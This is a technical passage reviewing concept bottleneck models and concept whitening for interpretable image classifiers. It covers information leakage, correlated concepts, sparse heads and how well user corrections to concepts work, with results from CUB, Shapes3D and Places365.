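Many CUB concepts belong to groups of alternatives, such as the possible shapes of a bill. If exactly one option in a group is always present, each label can be inferred from the others, so every concept in the group is redundant by the earlier definition, even if bill shape decides the species. Changing one label alone would give the bird two bill shapes or none, so a fair test of control has to switch one option off and another on.

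Shin and colleagues compared correcting CUB concepts one by one with correcting them in groups. When they started with the concepts the encoder was least sure of, halving the species error took 12 single concepts or 7 groups (about 28 concepts). They suggest that concepts in the same group add less new information than concepts from different groups. However, when they chose at random, it took 43 single concepts or 11 groups (about 44 concepts), so grouping made almost no difference to the number of concepts needed. Part of the gap between 12 and 28 concepts may come from averaging the uncertainty over each group, which they suspect loses information about which concepts to correct.

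Class-level labels can even cause a true correction to harm the class prediction. Most black terns in CUB have black underparts and a few have white ones, but majority voting labels every black tern's underparts as black. Shin and colleagues found that entering the true colour for a tern with white underparts could make the species prediction wrong.

Labels for hidden parts cause a similar problem. During interventions, Koh and colleagues set a concept to 0 if the relevant part of the bird wasn't visible, so 0 could mean "absent" or "not visible". Shin and colleagues applied this rule to photographs for which the encoder had predicted every concept correctly. Interventions should have changed nothing, but the species error rose to more than seven times its original level.

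### When the encoder can't tell two concepts apart

Positively correlated concepts create a different problem, because an encoder can use one as a stand-in for another. Heidemann and colleagues studied this with computer-generated scenes containing six kinds of solid shapes. They varied how often a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles) appeared together, then tested the encoder on scenes where the two were uncorrelated.

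The encoder always recognised the torus well. Its accuracy on the icosphere dropped once the training correlation reached about 0.9, and at lower correlations when there was less training data. If each shape appears in half the scenes, a correlation of 0.9 means only 5% of scenes contain one without the other. The encoder can learn to tell the shapes apart only from those scenes, so even common concepts have few useful examples when they overlap this much.

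At a correlation of 1, accuracy was 99.5% for the torus and 43.1% for the icosphere. In other pairs, accuracy fell for both concepts, as with the cube (66.1%) and the sphere (78.4%). Accuracy also fell for shapes outside the pair. When the cube always appeared with the torus, accuracy on the cylinder dropped to 77.2%, probably because the encoder normally learns shared features for cubes and cylinders. Training a separate network for each concept reduced this effect.

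An ordinary test set wouldn't reveal the problem, because it has the same correlations as the training data. Heidemann and colleagues therefore compared accuracy on images that contain both concepts in a pair, or neither, with accuracy on images that contain just one. In CUB, accuracy on images with just one concept was lower for the more strongly correlated pairs.

They also tried weighting training images that contained only one of the two shapes more heavily. At a correlation of 0.94, this raised accuracy on the icosphere from 71.9% to 80.6%. They call these results initial, and each of their artificial datasets had only one correlated pair, whereas real datasets usually have many. They trained only encoders, so their results don't show the effect on class predictions. But an encoder that uses the torus to predict both shapes gives the head two nearly identical activations, with little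 basis for choosing the right one.

### Heads that use few concepts

Many CBMs have a head trained to use few concepts, so that the explanation for each class is short. This is usually done with an L1 penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of the weights' absolute values to the loss and pushes many weights to exactly zero. For example, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) use one in *Discover-then-Name*, which finds concepts in a pretrained network and names them automatically.

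"Blue forehead" and "blue crown" are among the most strongly correlated pairs in CUB. Suppose the encoder gives them the same activation, a, in every training image. If their weights for a species are w₁ and w₂, they add w₁a + w₂a = (w₁ + w₂)a to its score, which depends only on the sum of the weights. Weights of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2 therefore give the same predictions and the same L1 penalty.

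If the crown activation has only 90% of the forehead activation's range, the crown needs a weight of 2.22 to have the same effect as a weight of 2 on the forehead. The L1 penalty is therefore smallest when all the weight is on the forehead. An L2 penalty, which uses squared weights, favours sharing the weight between equal activations, because 1² + 1² is less than 2² + 0².

If a bird's head is in shadow, the encoder may miss the blue on both parts. Setting "blue crown" to 1 then has no effect on the score, while setting "blue forehead" to 1 would raise it by up to 2 points. Ignoring a duplicate does no harm when the other concept is known, but here the encoder has got both wrong. *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* attributes the high effort of intervening mainly to treating concepts independently in this way, and models of concept dependence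 are meant to pass a correction on to related concepts. Duplicates are also more likely in long concept lists. *AnyBottle* (2026) warns that vocabularies of thousands of concepts lead to duplication and complicate intervention.

An L1 penalty also suppresses rare concepts more than common ones. Suppose a simple yes-or-no head predicts a class that is present exactly when one concept is present, and the concept is coded 0 or 1. If the concept appears in a fraction p of the images, it gets a non-zero weight only when the penalty's multiplier is below p(1 − p). That threshold is 0.25 for a concept in half the images and about 0.02 for one in 2% of them.

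A model can use many concepts overall even if it explains each class with only a few. If each of 200 classes used 5 of 200 concepts at random, 99.4% of the concepts would have a non-zero weight for at least one class. In *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2025) counted the concepts that had both a non-zero activation for a given image and a non-zero weight for at least one class. Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM are earlier models with sparse heads. The selective model keeps only the concepts that best match each image and sets the rest to zero.

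| Model | Concepts active per image, ImageNet (everyday objects) | Concepts active per image, CUB | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM | 93.7% | 99.95% | 78.1% | 74.4% |
| VLG-CBM | 70.2% | 98.7% | 78.8% | 75.4% |
| Selective model | 1.4% | 32.1% | 79.3% | 75.0% |

The selective model used far fewer concepts with little or no loss in accuracy. But the number of active concepts is a poor measure of control, because a concept counts as active however small its weight is. A sparse head can use nearly every concept for some class even if a particular concept has no effect on the choice between two similar species. In the selective model, a correction can also fail because a concept that remains unselected after a small change still has no effect on any class.

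Schrodi and colleagues also noticed in early experiments that their models relied too heavily on a single concept. A preprint of their work, *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024), attributes this to the sparsity of the weights but doesn't measure the effect on interventions. They addressed the problem with dropout, which randomly sets concepts to zero during training. At the preprint's dropout rate of 20%, a head that puts all its weight on one of two duplicate concepts loses their information 20% of the time, while a head that uses both loses it completely only 4% of the time.

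## First position: make each concept carry only its own meaning

The most direct remedy is to remove everything from an activation except its own concept. Almudévar and colleagues describe the activations produced by ordinary training as *sufficient* for their concepts but not *minimal*, because they can also contain other information. If the activation for "black bill" also reflects tail length, a user who changes it can't tell which of the two features changed the prediction. On this view, a model is no worse if removing the extra information lowers its accuracy, because the lost accuracy came from information that the concepts didn't explain.

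Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), give the example of a classifier that has to tell cats from dogs using the concepts "fur" and "tail". Both animals have fur and a tail, so the true concept labels can't distinguish them. But the encoder can give cats a slightly higher value for fur than for tail, and dogs the reverse, and the head can compare the two values. Suppose a dog gets 0.95 for fur and 0.97 for tail, and the head correctly predicts a dog. If a user then correctly confirms that the animal has fur by setting that concept to 1, fur becomes higher than tail and the prediction changes to cat.

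### Hard concepts and independent training

Havasi and colleagues prevent this by passing only 0s and 1s to the head and training the head on true labels. For each photograph, they randomly draw a 0 or 1 for every concept using the encoder's probabilities, run the head on the result, and average the class predictions over 200 draws.

For the dog above, 92% of draws include both fur and a tail, and for these the head gives cat and dog equal probability. The other draws still contain a faint signal, because dog draws lack fur slightly more often than a tail, and cat draws lack a tail slightly more often than fur. A head trained on such draws could learn this pattern, but one trained on true labels can't, because those labels include no cat or dog without fur. Part of the protection therefore comes from independent training, not from the 0s and 1s.

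Plain rounding also discards the encoder's confidence, which can be useful. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* uses Monte Carlo dropout to try to preserve it, switching off random parts of the network during prediction as well as training. The encoder runs many times, and the head receives the average of the rounded outputs. On the paper's artificial data with uninformative concepts, this kept accuracy at 49.7%, about chance, compared with 83.7% when the outputs were averaged without rounding.

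In another task, one class consisted of examples whose concept was impossible to determine. Accuracy was 51.9% with plain hard concepts and 95.2% with Monte Carlo dropout. The paper treats this gain as a legitimate use of uncertainty. But a true label doesn't indicate how hard the concept was to recognise, so most of the 43-point gain is leakage by the definition used so far. Requiring strictly pure concepts would mean losing that part of the gain.

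### Impossible animals and missing concepts

Havasi and colleagues say hard models are less accurate because the encoder predicts each concept separately and because the concept list may be incomplete.

Separate predictions are a problem for concepts that exclude each other. If the encoder gives "fur" and "scales" a probability of 0.5 each, a quarter of the draws have both and another quarter have neither. A soft head can learn that two values of 0.5 mean "one or the other", but a hard head receives animals that don't exist. The solution of Havasi and colleagues is an autoregressive encoder, which predicts the concepts in sequence and uses the earlier ones to predict each new one:

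p(c|x) = p(c₁|x) × p(c₂|x, c₁) × … × p(cₖ|x, c₁, …, cₖ₋₁).

If a draw includes fur, the probability of scales then falls to nearly 0.

Corrections need an extra step, because a correction to a late concept should also affect the earlier ones. Suppose the encoder predicts fur first, half of its draws include fur, and a user then confirms that the animal has scales. Havasi and colleagues weight each draw by the probability that the encoder would have given to the user's correction. Draws with fur get a weight near 0 and draws without it get a weight near 1, so the final prediction relies almost entirely on the draws without fur.

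They tested this on CUB and on hospital records from 17,289 patients. The hospital task was to predict an early warning score from 0 to 15, which adds up points for abnormal vital signs. The 22 concepts included "severe hypotension", worth 3 points, and "mild fever", worth 1. Both concept sets were complete. In the table, concept accuracy is the share of examples where the model predicted *every* concept correctly.

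| Model | Concept accuracy, hospital | Class accuracy, hospital | Concept accuracy, CUB | Class accuracy, CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 38.7% | 45.9% | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, joint (λ = 1) | 38.7% | 48.0% | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint (λ = 0.01) | 32.1% | 47.9% | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% |

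The joint model with λ = 0.01 is a clear case of leakage. It identified the species of 82.1% of the birds but almost never got all 112 concepts right. The autoregressive model was nearly as accurate on species and was far better at predicting the concepts.

The comparison on CUB isn't quite fair, though. The plain hard model and the soft independent model train their encoders on the same objective, so they should have the same concept accuracy. They do on the hospital data, but on CUB the hard model was 20 points better. It trained for 150 passes through the data instead of 60, which probably explains much of the gap. Its head was also a small neural network, while the soft models had linear heads. The autoregressive model trained for 200 passes, and each took longer, so its training took about five times as long as a soft model's.

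Other comparisons are less favourable to hard concepts. Park found almost no difference in accuracy on CUB, while *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* reports 64.4% for a hard independent model and 70.8% for a soft joint one.

The intervention results are more convincing. When Havasi and colleagues supplied true concept values, the soft joint and sequential models quickly became less accurate and still made mistakes when every concept was correct. The hard models improved, and the autoregressive one did best on both tasks. The soft independent model also improved, even though its head accepts decimals, which again suggests that much of the benefit comes from independent training.

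When the concept list is incomplete, Havasi and colleagues add a residual channel, which they call a side-channel. It consists of binary activations (100 for CUB) that the model learns without labels. A small additional network can estimate these activations from the named concepts alone, so users can choose between a prediction that uses the whole image and one that depends only on the named concepts.

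The difference between the two predictions also shows how much the list leaves out. Havasi and colleagues define completeness as

I(Y;C) / I(Y;C,X),

the share of the available information about the class that the concepts contain. In the majority-vote task with one hidden concept, the two listed concepts provide half of the 1 bit of information about the class, so the completeness is 0.5.

When the researchers removed concepts from the training data, the residual channel let the hard model match the accuracy of the leaky soft model. Without the channel's information, accuracy fell to that of an ordinary hard model. Correcting concepts remained effective, although on CUB it worked less well when the model had only one or two groups of concepts. Koh and colleagues had worried that such a channel would carry all the information about the class and make corrections useless. That didn't happen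 in these experiments, but nothing in the training objective prevents it.

### A penalty on everything except the concept

Hard concepts discard the extra information just before it reaches the head. Almudévar and colleagues instead train the encoder not to include it. Their Minimal CBM treats the activation of concept j as a random variable Zⱼ, equal to the encoder's output plus random noise, and tries to minimise

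I(Zⱼ;X|Cⱼ),

the information that the activation holds about the image when the true concept label is already known. If this is zero, all images with the same label produce the same distribution of activations, and the head has no decimals to decode.

This quantity can also be written with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only if they are identical:

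I(Zⱼ;X|Cⱼ) = E[KL(p(zⱼ|x) ‖ p(zⱼ|cⱼ))].

Here p(zⱼ|x) is the distribution of activations for one image, p(zⱼ|cⱼ) is the distribution for all images with the same label, and E is the average over the data. The second distribution is hard to calculate because it depends on every image with that label. Almudévar and colleagues replace it with q(zⱼ|cⱼ), the output of a "representation head" that predicts the activation from the label alone. This gives

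E[KL(p(zⱼ|x) ‖ q(zⱼ|cⱼ))] = I(Zⱼ;X|Cⱼ) + E[KL(p(zⱼ|cⱼ) ‖ q(zⱼ|cⱼ))].

The last term can't be negative, so the left-hand side is an upper bound on the leakage, and reducing it to zero removes the leakage. The bound equals the leakage only if q matches the true distribution, although the paper presents minimising the two as equivalent.

The penalty becomes very simple when both distributions are normal with a variance of 1. It is then half the squared distance between the encoder's output and a target:

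½(fⱼ(x) − gⱼ)², where gⱼ is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent.

Training adds this term, weighted by γ, to the usual class and concept penalties. A user corrects a concept by setting its activation to 3 or −3, the values the head was trained to take as input, so the percentiles that Koh and colleagues used are unnecessary. The method can also treat bill shape as one concept with several possible values, which avoids the problem of birds with two bill shapes.

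The noise hides small differences between images in any one activation, but a head can combine those differences across many activations. Suppose the encoder outputs 3.1 for every concept of a crow and 2.9 for every concept of a blackbird. The penalty is only 0.005 per concept. With one activation, a head could tell the birds apart 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. With 112 activations and independent noise, it could tell them apart about 85% of the time.

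Almudévar and colleagues tested their model with deliberately incomplete concept lists. For CUB, they used 12 groups of attributes as concepts and left out the other 15. For Shapes3D, they left out the colours of the floor and wall, so the remaining true concepts can't determine the object's shape. Leakage in the table is the share of uncertainty about the missing attributes that the activations removed beyond what the true concepts did.

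| Model | Leakage, Shapes3D | Class accuracy, Shapes3D | Leakage, CUB | Class accuracy, CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 18.1% | 100.0% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 18.4% | 29.7% | 3.9% | 75.5% |
| Minimal CBM, low γ | 2.5% | 100.0% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Minimal CBM, medium γ | 0.2% | 32.2% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
| Minimal CBM, high γ | 0.0% | 30.1% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

With a high enough γ, the penalty removed all measurable leakage in Shapes3D, and accuracy fell to about what the listed concepts can support. With a low γ, the leakage score was only 2.5%, but the model still classified every object correctly, which is impossible using the listed concepts alone. Its activations probably contained the shape itself, which a test for wall and floor colour would largely miss. A low leakage score for selected attributes is therefore weak evidence that a model is pure.

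On CUB, leakage fell by about a third at most, from 3.8 ± 0.8 to 2.4 ± 1.0, and the error bars overlap. Average concept accuracy hardly changed, from 96.3% for the ordinary CBM to 95.8% for the strictest Minimal CBM. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing leakage completely is still difficult for varied photographs.

They also use the table to criticise hard models, whose leakage scores were no better than an ordinary CBM's. But they measured leakage in the representation before the model converts it to 0s and 1s. Control depends on whether leaked information reaches the class predictions, and the autoregressive model's 29.7% accuracy on Shapes3D suggests that it didn't.

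On CUB and CIFAR-10, the Minimal CBMs with low and medium γ responded best to corrections, especially when the experimenters corrected only some concepts. On a set of animal photographs where all the models leaked little, correcting concepts worked about equally well in every model. This fits the claim that leakage makes corrections fail.

### Compressing the concepts as a whole

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* adds a similar penalty but applies it to all the information the activations hold about the image. For a single activation, this total has two parts:

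I(Zⱼ;X) = I(Zⱼ;Cⱼ) + I(Zⱼ;X|Cⱼ).

The first part is information about the concept, and the second is everything else. Penalising the total discourages both parts, so the model relies on its concept and class penalties to preserve the useful part. The paper tests two versions of this penalty, one based on a mathematical bound and the other on a direct estimate of the information.

Both versions of the penalty helped a soft joint model on CUB. With the bound, species accuracy rose from 70.8% to 72.7%, and the oracle impurity score fell from 4.69 to 2.01. This score compares how well the activations predict one another's concepts with how well the true labels do. Missing concepts affected the score more than the penalty did. After the experimenters removed the half of the concepts that best predicted the species, the score was 16.3 without the penalty and 13.3 with it. For the hard independent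 model with all its concepts, the penalty barely changed the score (3.77 to 3.58).

The paper also reports accuracy averaged over different numbers of corrected concept groups, which was 54.4% for the ordinary soft joint model and 65.6% for the version with the bound. The advantage disappeared when the experimenters replaced 64 of the 112 concepts with random ones (32.1% and 30.5%). Both models had higher accuracy than these averages before any corrections, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the penalised models improved with every corrected group. The comparison between models is therefore safer to rely on than the averages themselves.

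It isn't clear that the penalty works for the reason given. The paper reports that ordinary CBMs sometimes compressed the image more than the penalised models did, and suggests that the ordinary ones threw away useful information. Raising the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 0.9 also barely changed accuracy. The penalised models add learned noise to their concept activations, which may account for part of the improvement, since noise alone can hide small differences from the head.

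### Blocking particular routes

Another option is to limit which classes each concept can affect. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* has the designer choose the allowed connections and sets all others to zero. In its main test, on small pictures of clothing, "tops" connects to T-shirts, pullovers and shirts but not to ankle boots. The eight concepts can't separate all the classes, so even a head given their true values reached only 60.0% accuracy.

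An ordinary CBM scored 91.2%, so at least 31 points came from leakage. With the restricted connections, accuracy was about 57% and the measured leakage was zero. Links between concepts by themselves left 30 points of leakage, or 8 if the model also treated alternatives as mutually exclusive. Restricting the connections prevents the model from storing information about shirts in the activation for "shoes". Leakage is still possible, because the activation for "tops" could take different values for shirts and pullovers.

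In *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026) limit the number of concepts instead. They studied photographs of people performing 200 activities, using automatically generated concepts such as "a stove". In one photograph of frying, 332 concepts contributed to the score. The 307 smallest contributions added up to about as much as the top 8, and removing those 307 changed the prediction from "frying" to "cooking".

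Tong and colleagues' filter keeps the k largest activations in each image and sets the others to zero. With k = 30, accuracy was 37.5%, compared with about 12% for a model whose sparse weights limited it to a similar number of concepts. They also measured bias amplification, which is how much more a model's predictions reveal about a person's gender than equally accurate predictions with random errors would. The filter reduced this only slightly, from 8.19% to 7.84%, and raised accuracy from 41.5% to 43.4%. The activations that pass the filter are still soft, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that leakage remains.

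In *GlanceNets*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022) define a pure activation as one that depends on a single real-world factor and always rises or always falls with it. They add that some leakage comes from images unlike any the model was trained on. Their model therefore rejects images that lie too far from the training classes or that it can't reconstruct well.

They trained on handwritten 4s and 5s and tested on the other digits, with the task of telling odd from even. Leakage, measured as twice the distance between accuracy and 50%, was 28% for an ordinary CBM and about 2% for a GlanceNet. The GlanceNet rejected about 85% of the test images and assigned them random labels. Without this rejection step, its leakage was about 30%, so the low score mostly reflects the random labels, not purer activations. Rejection also can't reduce leakage on familiar images, such as ordinary CUB photographs.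 *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) nevertheless describes GlanceNets as the only known CBMs that explicitly train for this kind of alignment, though it notes that they need many concept labels.

### What pure concepts still allow

If the concept list is incomplete, keeping concepts pure limits accuracy to 60% for the clothing pictures and about 30% for Shapes3D. Supporters of pure concepts can accept this limit, add more concepts, or add a residual channel. A residual channel keeps the named concepts pure but leaves part of each prediction unexplained.

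Another drawback of adding concepts is that, with enough of them, even meaningless concepts can identify the class. Eight binary concepts have 256 possible combinations, enough to give each of 200 species its own code. This is why 100 random hard concepts could predict whether digits were odd or even with 78% accuracy, and why Mahinpei and colleagues warn that hard concepts may not be enough to keep out unintended information.

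Tong and colleagues found a similar problem with real concept names. They removed the concepts most associated with gender, such as "a necktie" and "a blouse", and retrained the model, but its predictions were no less biased. They suspect the model had learned to infer gender from the remaining concepts. When they set the gendered concepts to zero without retraining, bias amplification fell by only 0.3 to 0.5 points.

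Purity also doesn't solve near-duplicates such as "blue crown" and "blue forehead", because a sparse head could still ignore one of them. Mahinpei and colleagues recommend training activations to share as little information as possible, but only when the concepts are independent, so the recommendation doesn't apply to these two.

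## Second position: put the concepts on uncorrelated axes by whitening

Even if the activations for "blue crown" and "blue forehead" each encoded only their own concept, they would still be correlated. Concept whitening (CW) removes that correlation. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) presents it as a method for ordinary image networks, not CBMs. It replaces one existing layer and aligns some of that layer's axes with named concepts. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) compares CW to principal components analysis, but in CW, labelled examples determine the directions of the named axes.

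### Why concepts overlap in an ordinary layer

A layer turns each image into a list of numbers, one per unit, so each image is a point in a space with one axis per unit. To find the concept "airplane" in that space after training, we can look for a single unit that responds to airplanes, or for a direction, meaning a weighted combination of units. A method called TCAV, for example, finds a direction by training a linear classifier to separate airplane images from others.

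Chen and colleagues argue that neither approach is reliable. A unit that responds to airplanes may hold only part of the layer's information about them, with the rest spread across other units. Directions are unreliable because unrelated concepts can have almost the same one.

In an invented example, a layer has two units, airplane images average (11, 10), bed images average (10, 11), and all images together average (10, 10). Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Measured from the origin, the airplane and bed averages have a cosine similarity of 0.995, because both point mostly toward the overall mean. Subtracting that mean first turns them into (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles.

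Many image networks already use batch normalisation, which gives each unit a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 within each batch of training images. But it doesn't remove correlations between units. If two units have a correlation of 0.8, the images plotted on those two units form a long, thin cloud along the diagonal. Concepts centred on (3, 2) and (2, 3) then have a cosine similarity of 0.92, even though they lie on opposite sides of the cloud's long axis.

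More recently, Zhou and Gerych (2026), in *ConceptBasis*, also found overlap among the directions of 256 visual concepts in a model of images and captions. When they computed each direction from the average of a concept's images, the typical (root-mean-square) cosine similarity between two directions was 0.171. It fell to 0.111 when they controlled for concepts that appear in the same photographs, so some of the overlap came from the photographs and some from the model. CW builds right angles between directions into the network, whereas Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, correct the directions after training by penalizing any that are not at right angles. They report that removing one concept then has less effect on the concepts correlated with it.

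### Whitening the layer

Let z be the layer's list of d numbers for an image, μ the mean of z over a batch, and Σ the covariance matrix, which holds each unit's variance on its diagonal and each pair's covariance elsewhere. CW first computes

ψ(z) = W(z − μ), where WᵀW = Σ⁻¹.

Subtracting μ centres the data. Multiplying by W gives every axis a variance of 1 and every pair of axes a correlation of 0. With a single unit, W would be 1 divided by the standard deviation.

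*Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation* (Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer, 2015) explains that infinitely many matrices satisfy this condition. If W does, then so does QᵀW for any orthogonal matrix Q, which rotates or reflects the data without stretching it. Whitening makes the cloud of data points equally wide in every direction, and rotating or reflecting it afterwards doesn't change that. CW therefore can choose a Q that aligns the axes with concepts.

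For W itself, Chen and colleagues use ZCA whitening:

W = Σ^(−1/2) = DΛ^(−1/2)Dᵀ.

The columns of D are the cloud's axes, from longest to shortest, and Λ holds the variance along each one. Read from right to left, the ZCA formula rotates the cloud onto those axes, rescales each to a variance of 1, and rotates the cloud back. Kessy and colleagues prove that ZCA keeps the whitened values as close as possible to the original ones in total squared distance. *Decorrelated Batch Normalization* (2018) reports much better training with the final rotation, because without it the axes can swap places from one batch to the next.

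Computing D and Λ for every batch is slow on graphics processors. Chen and colleagues therefore borrow a shortcut from Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Iterative Normalization*. It divides Σ by its trace (the sum of its diagonal entries) to get Σₙ, starts from P₀ = I, the identity matrix, and repeats

Pₖ = ½(3Pₖ₋₁ − Pₖ₋₁³Σₙ).

This is a form of Newton's method, and dividing by the trace ensures that it converges. The last P, divided by the square root of the trace, is approximately W. For two units with a correlation of 0.8, their output correlation falls to 0.42 after two rounds and below 0.01 after five. Directions with little variance take the longest to whiten, so stopping early leaves some correlation in them. Huang and colleagues see this as an advantage because it makes the method less sensitive to small batches.

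### Rotating it towards the concepts

Nothing so far connects the axes with concepts. For that, CW needs a set of example images for each concept. These can come from a separate collection, so the main dataset needs no concept labels and the concept images need no class labels. CW then looks for the rotation that maximises

Σⱼ (1/nⱼ) Σᵢ qⱼᵀψ(zᵢ⁽ʲ⁾), subject to QᵀQ = I,

where qⱼ is column j of Q and zᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ is the i-th of the nⱼ examples of concept j. In words, the examples of each concept should score as high as possible on that concept's axis, on average, while all the axes stay at right angles. The objective contains no direct penalty when examples of *other* concepts score high on the axis.

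An ordinary gradient step would break the right angles, so Chen and colleagues update Q with the Cayley transform. Let G be the gradient of the negative of the objective with respect to Q, and let A = GQᵀ − QGᵀ. The update is

Q ← (I + (η/2)A)⁻¹(I − (η/2)A)Q,

where η is the step size. Because Aᵀ = −A, the matrix in front of Q is always orthogonal, so Q stays orthogonal too. With only two axes, each update turns them by an angle of 2 arctan(ηa/2), where a is the size of the off-diagonal entry in A. Chen and colleagues average G over recent updates and search for a good η each time.

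Training alternates between the class and the concepts:

1. Take a batch from the main dataset and adjust the network's weights to reduce the class loss, with Q fixed.
2. Update the running averages of μ and W, which the network will use after training.
3. After every 20th batch, take a batch of examples for each concept and update Q, with everything else fixed.

Each unit in an image network produces a feature map, a grid with one value for each region of the picture. CW treats every position in the grid as a separate data point when it whitens the layer, but the alignment objective needs a single activation per image. Chen and colleagues tried the mean of the map, its maximum, the mean of its positive values, and the mean after max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block of the grid. They chose the last because it works for both colours spread across a picture and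 objects in one corner.

When the activation is a plain mean and W is fixed, finding the best Q is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which a singular value decomposition solves exactly. "Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition" describes finding the best Q as generally intractable, which is too pessimistic for this case. With max pooling, the objective is no longer linear in Q, so gradient steps make more sense.

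### Two concepts with a correlation of 0.8

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that one activation, a₁, measures "airplane" and another, a₂, measures "sky". Both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Then

Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]] and W = [[1.49, −0.75], [−0.75, 1.49]].

Suppose also that the two sets of examples mirror each other, so that swapping a₁ and a₂ in the airplane examples' scores gives the sky examples' scores. By symmetry, the best Q is then the identity, so no rotation is needed. Axis 1 equals 1.49a₁ − 0.75a₂, and axis 2 equals 1.49a₂ − 0.75a₁.

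| Image | a₁ (airplane) | a₂ (sky) | Axis 1 | Axis 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane in a hangar | 1 | 0 | 1.49 | −0.75 |
| Airplane in the sky | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Empty sky | 0 | 1 | −0.75 | 1.49 |

The first two images have the same airplane activation, one standard deviation above average, but on the whitened airplane axis the airplane in the sky scores 0.75, half as much as the one in the hangar. Each axis now represents one concept without the other, so a user who took 0.75 as weak evidence of an airplane would be misreading it.

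Whitening separates the concepts. The cosine similarity between the two originally centred on (3, 2) and (2, 3) falls from 0.92 to 0.47. But the new axes don't match the original activations exactly. By a formula from Kessy and colleagues, axis 1 has a correlation of 0.89 with a₁ and 0.45 with a₂. The correlation with a₂ is positive, even though a₂ has a negative weight, because images with a lot of sky tend to have airplanes in them.

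The effect is more extreme for near-duplicates. With a correlation of 0.99, the weights become 5.35 and −4.65. The difference between the two activations accounts for 0.5% of the variance before whitening and half the variance of each axis afterward. For "blue crown" and "blue forehead", much of that difference could be encoder noise.

### A layer without a bottleneck

In CW, the head is all the layers after the whitened one, and it isn't restricted to the named concepts. The 16th layer of ResNet18, the network in most of Chen and colleagues' experiments, has 512 axes. If a user names seven concepts, the head also receives the other 505 axes. In CBM terms, those 505 axes are a very large residual channel. *Multi-Granularity Concept Whitening for Neural Network Interpretability* (Barton, Le, Rudin and colleagues) points out that the network can mix information on the unlabelled axes in any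 way. The head also receives the whole feature map for each named axis, rather than a single number.

Alignment also changes only the rotation. The layers before it learn from the class loss, so they may represent a concept poorly if it doesn't help predict the class, and a rotation can't add the missing information.

Rotation and exact whitening are both reversible, so neither discards information, and there is little reason to expect accuracy to fall. Chen and colleagues tested this on Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. They took four networks that others had trained, replaced one batch normalisation layer in each with CW, and trained for one more pass through the data. The concepts were types of object from the COCO collection, and the objects were cropped out of their photographs. Each run used three random concepts, and the figures in the table are averages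 over five runs and several positions for the layer.

| Network | Accuracy, original | Accuracy with CW |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 53.6% | 53.3% |
| ResNet18 | 54.5% | 53.9% |
| ResNet50 | 54.7% | 54.9% |
| DenseNet161 | 55.3% | 55.5% |

Every difference is below 1 point, and the small gains may be due to the extra training. Going from three concepts to nine lowered ResNet18's accuracy by less than half a point. The reduction with CW is similarly small outside image recognition. *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds* (Joseph, Kiem and colleagues, 2025) reports 84.9% with CW and 85.6% with batch normalisation for classifying crystal structures.

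CW therefore makes an existing network easier to inspect with little extra effort. But the head can use every axis, so these accuracies don't show that it relies on the named ones.

### How well the axes match their concepts

Chen and colleagues measured separation by comparing pairs of concept images in the 16th layer of ResNet18, trained with seven concepts. Let dₚᵣ be the average cosine similarity between an image of concept p and an image of concept r. They divided it by the similarity within each concept:

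dₚᵣ / √(dₚₚdᵣᵣ).

A value near 1 means that images of two different concepts are about as similar as images of the same concept.

| Layer | Normalised similarity between concepts | Similarity before normalising |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Batch normalisation with an extra concept loss | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Concept whitening | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The middle row is the most informative for CBMs because that network had an additional loss, much like a CBM's concept penalty, that trained one axis to recognise each concept. Its concepts still overlapped heavily. Chen and colleagues conclude that a layer can distinguish concepts well without giving them separate directions.

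Although the paper doesn't discuss it, the two columns also imply that whitening spreads out images of the same concept as well as separating different concepts. Dividing the raw figure of 0.05 by the normalised figure of 0.35 gives a similarity within a concept of about 0.14, compared with about 0.8 for batch normalisation.

Chen and colleagues measured each axis's purity by its AUC for separating images of its concept from images of the other 79 COCO objects. They compared CW with two methods that find directions after training, one of them TCAV, and with the best single unit in an ordinary network. CW's axes were generally purer over 14 concepts. The next table shows how CW's AUC depends on the layer's position and on how the feature map is reduced to one number.

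| Activation | Airplane, layer 2 | Airplane, layer 16 | Bed, layer 2 | Bed, layer 16 | Person, layer 2 | Person, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.820 | 0.981 | 0.687 | 0.853 | 0.714 | 0.918 |
| Maximum | 0.716 | 0.992 | 0.589 | 0.904 | 0.759 | 0.969 |
| Mean of positive values | 0.798 | 0.992 | 0.614 | 0.924 | 0.757 | 0.968 |
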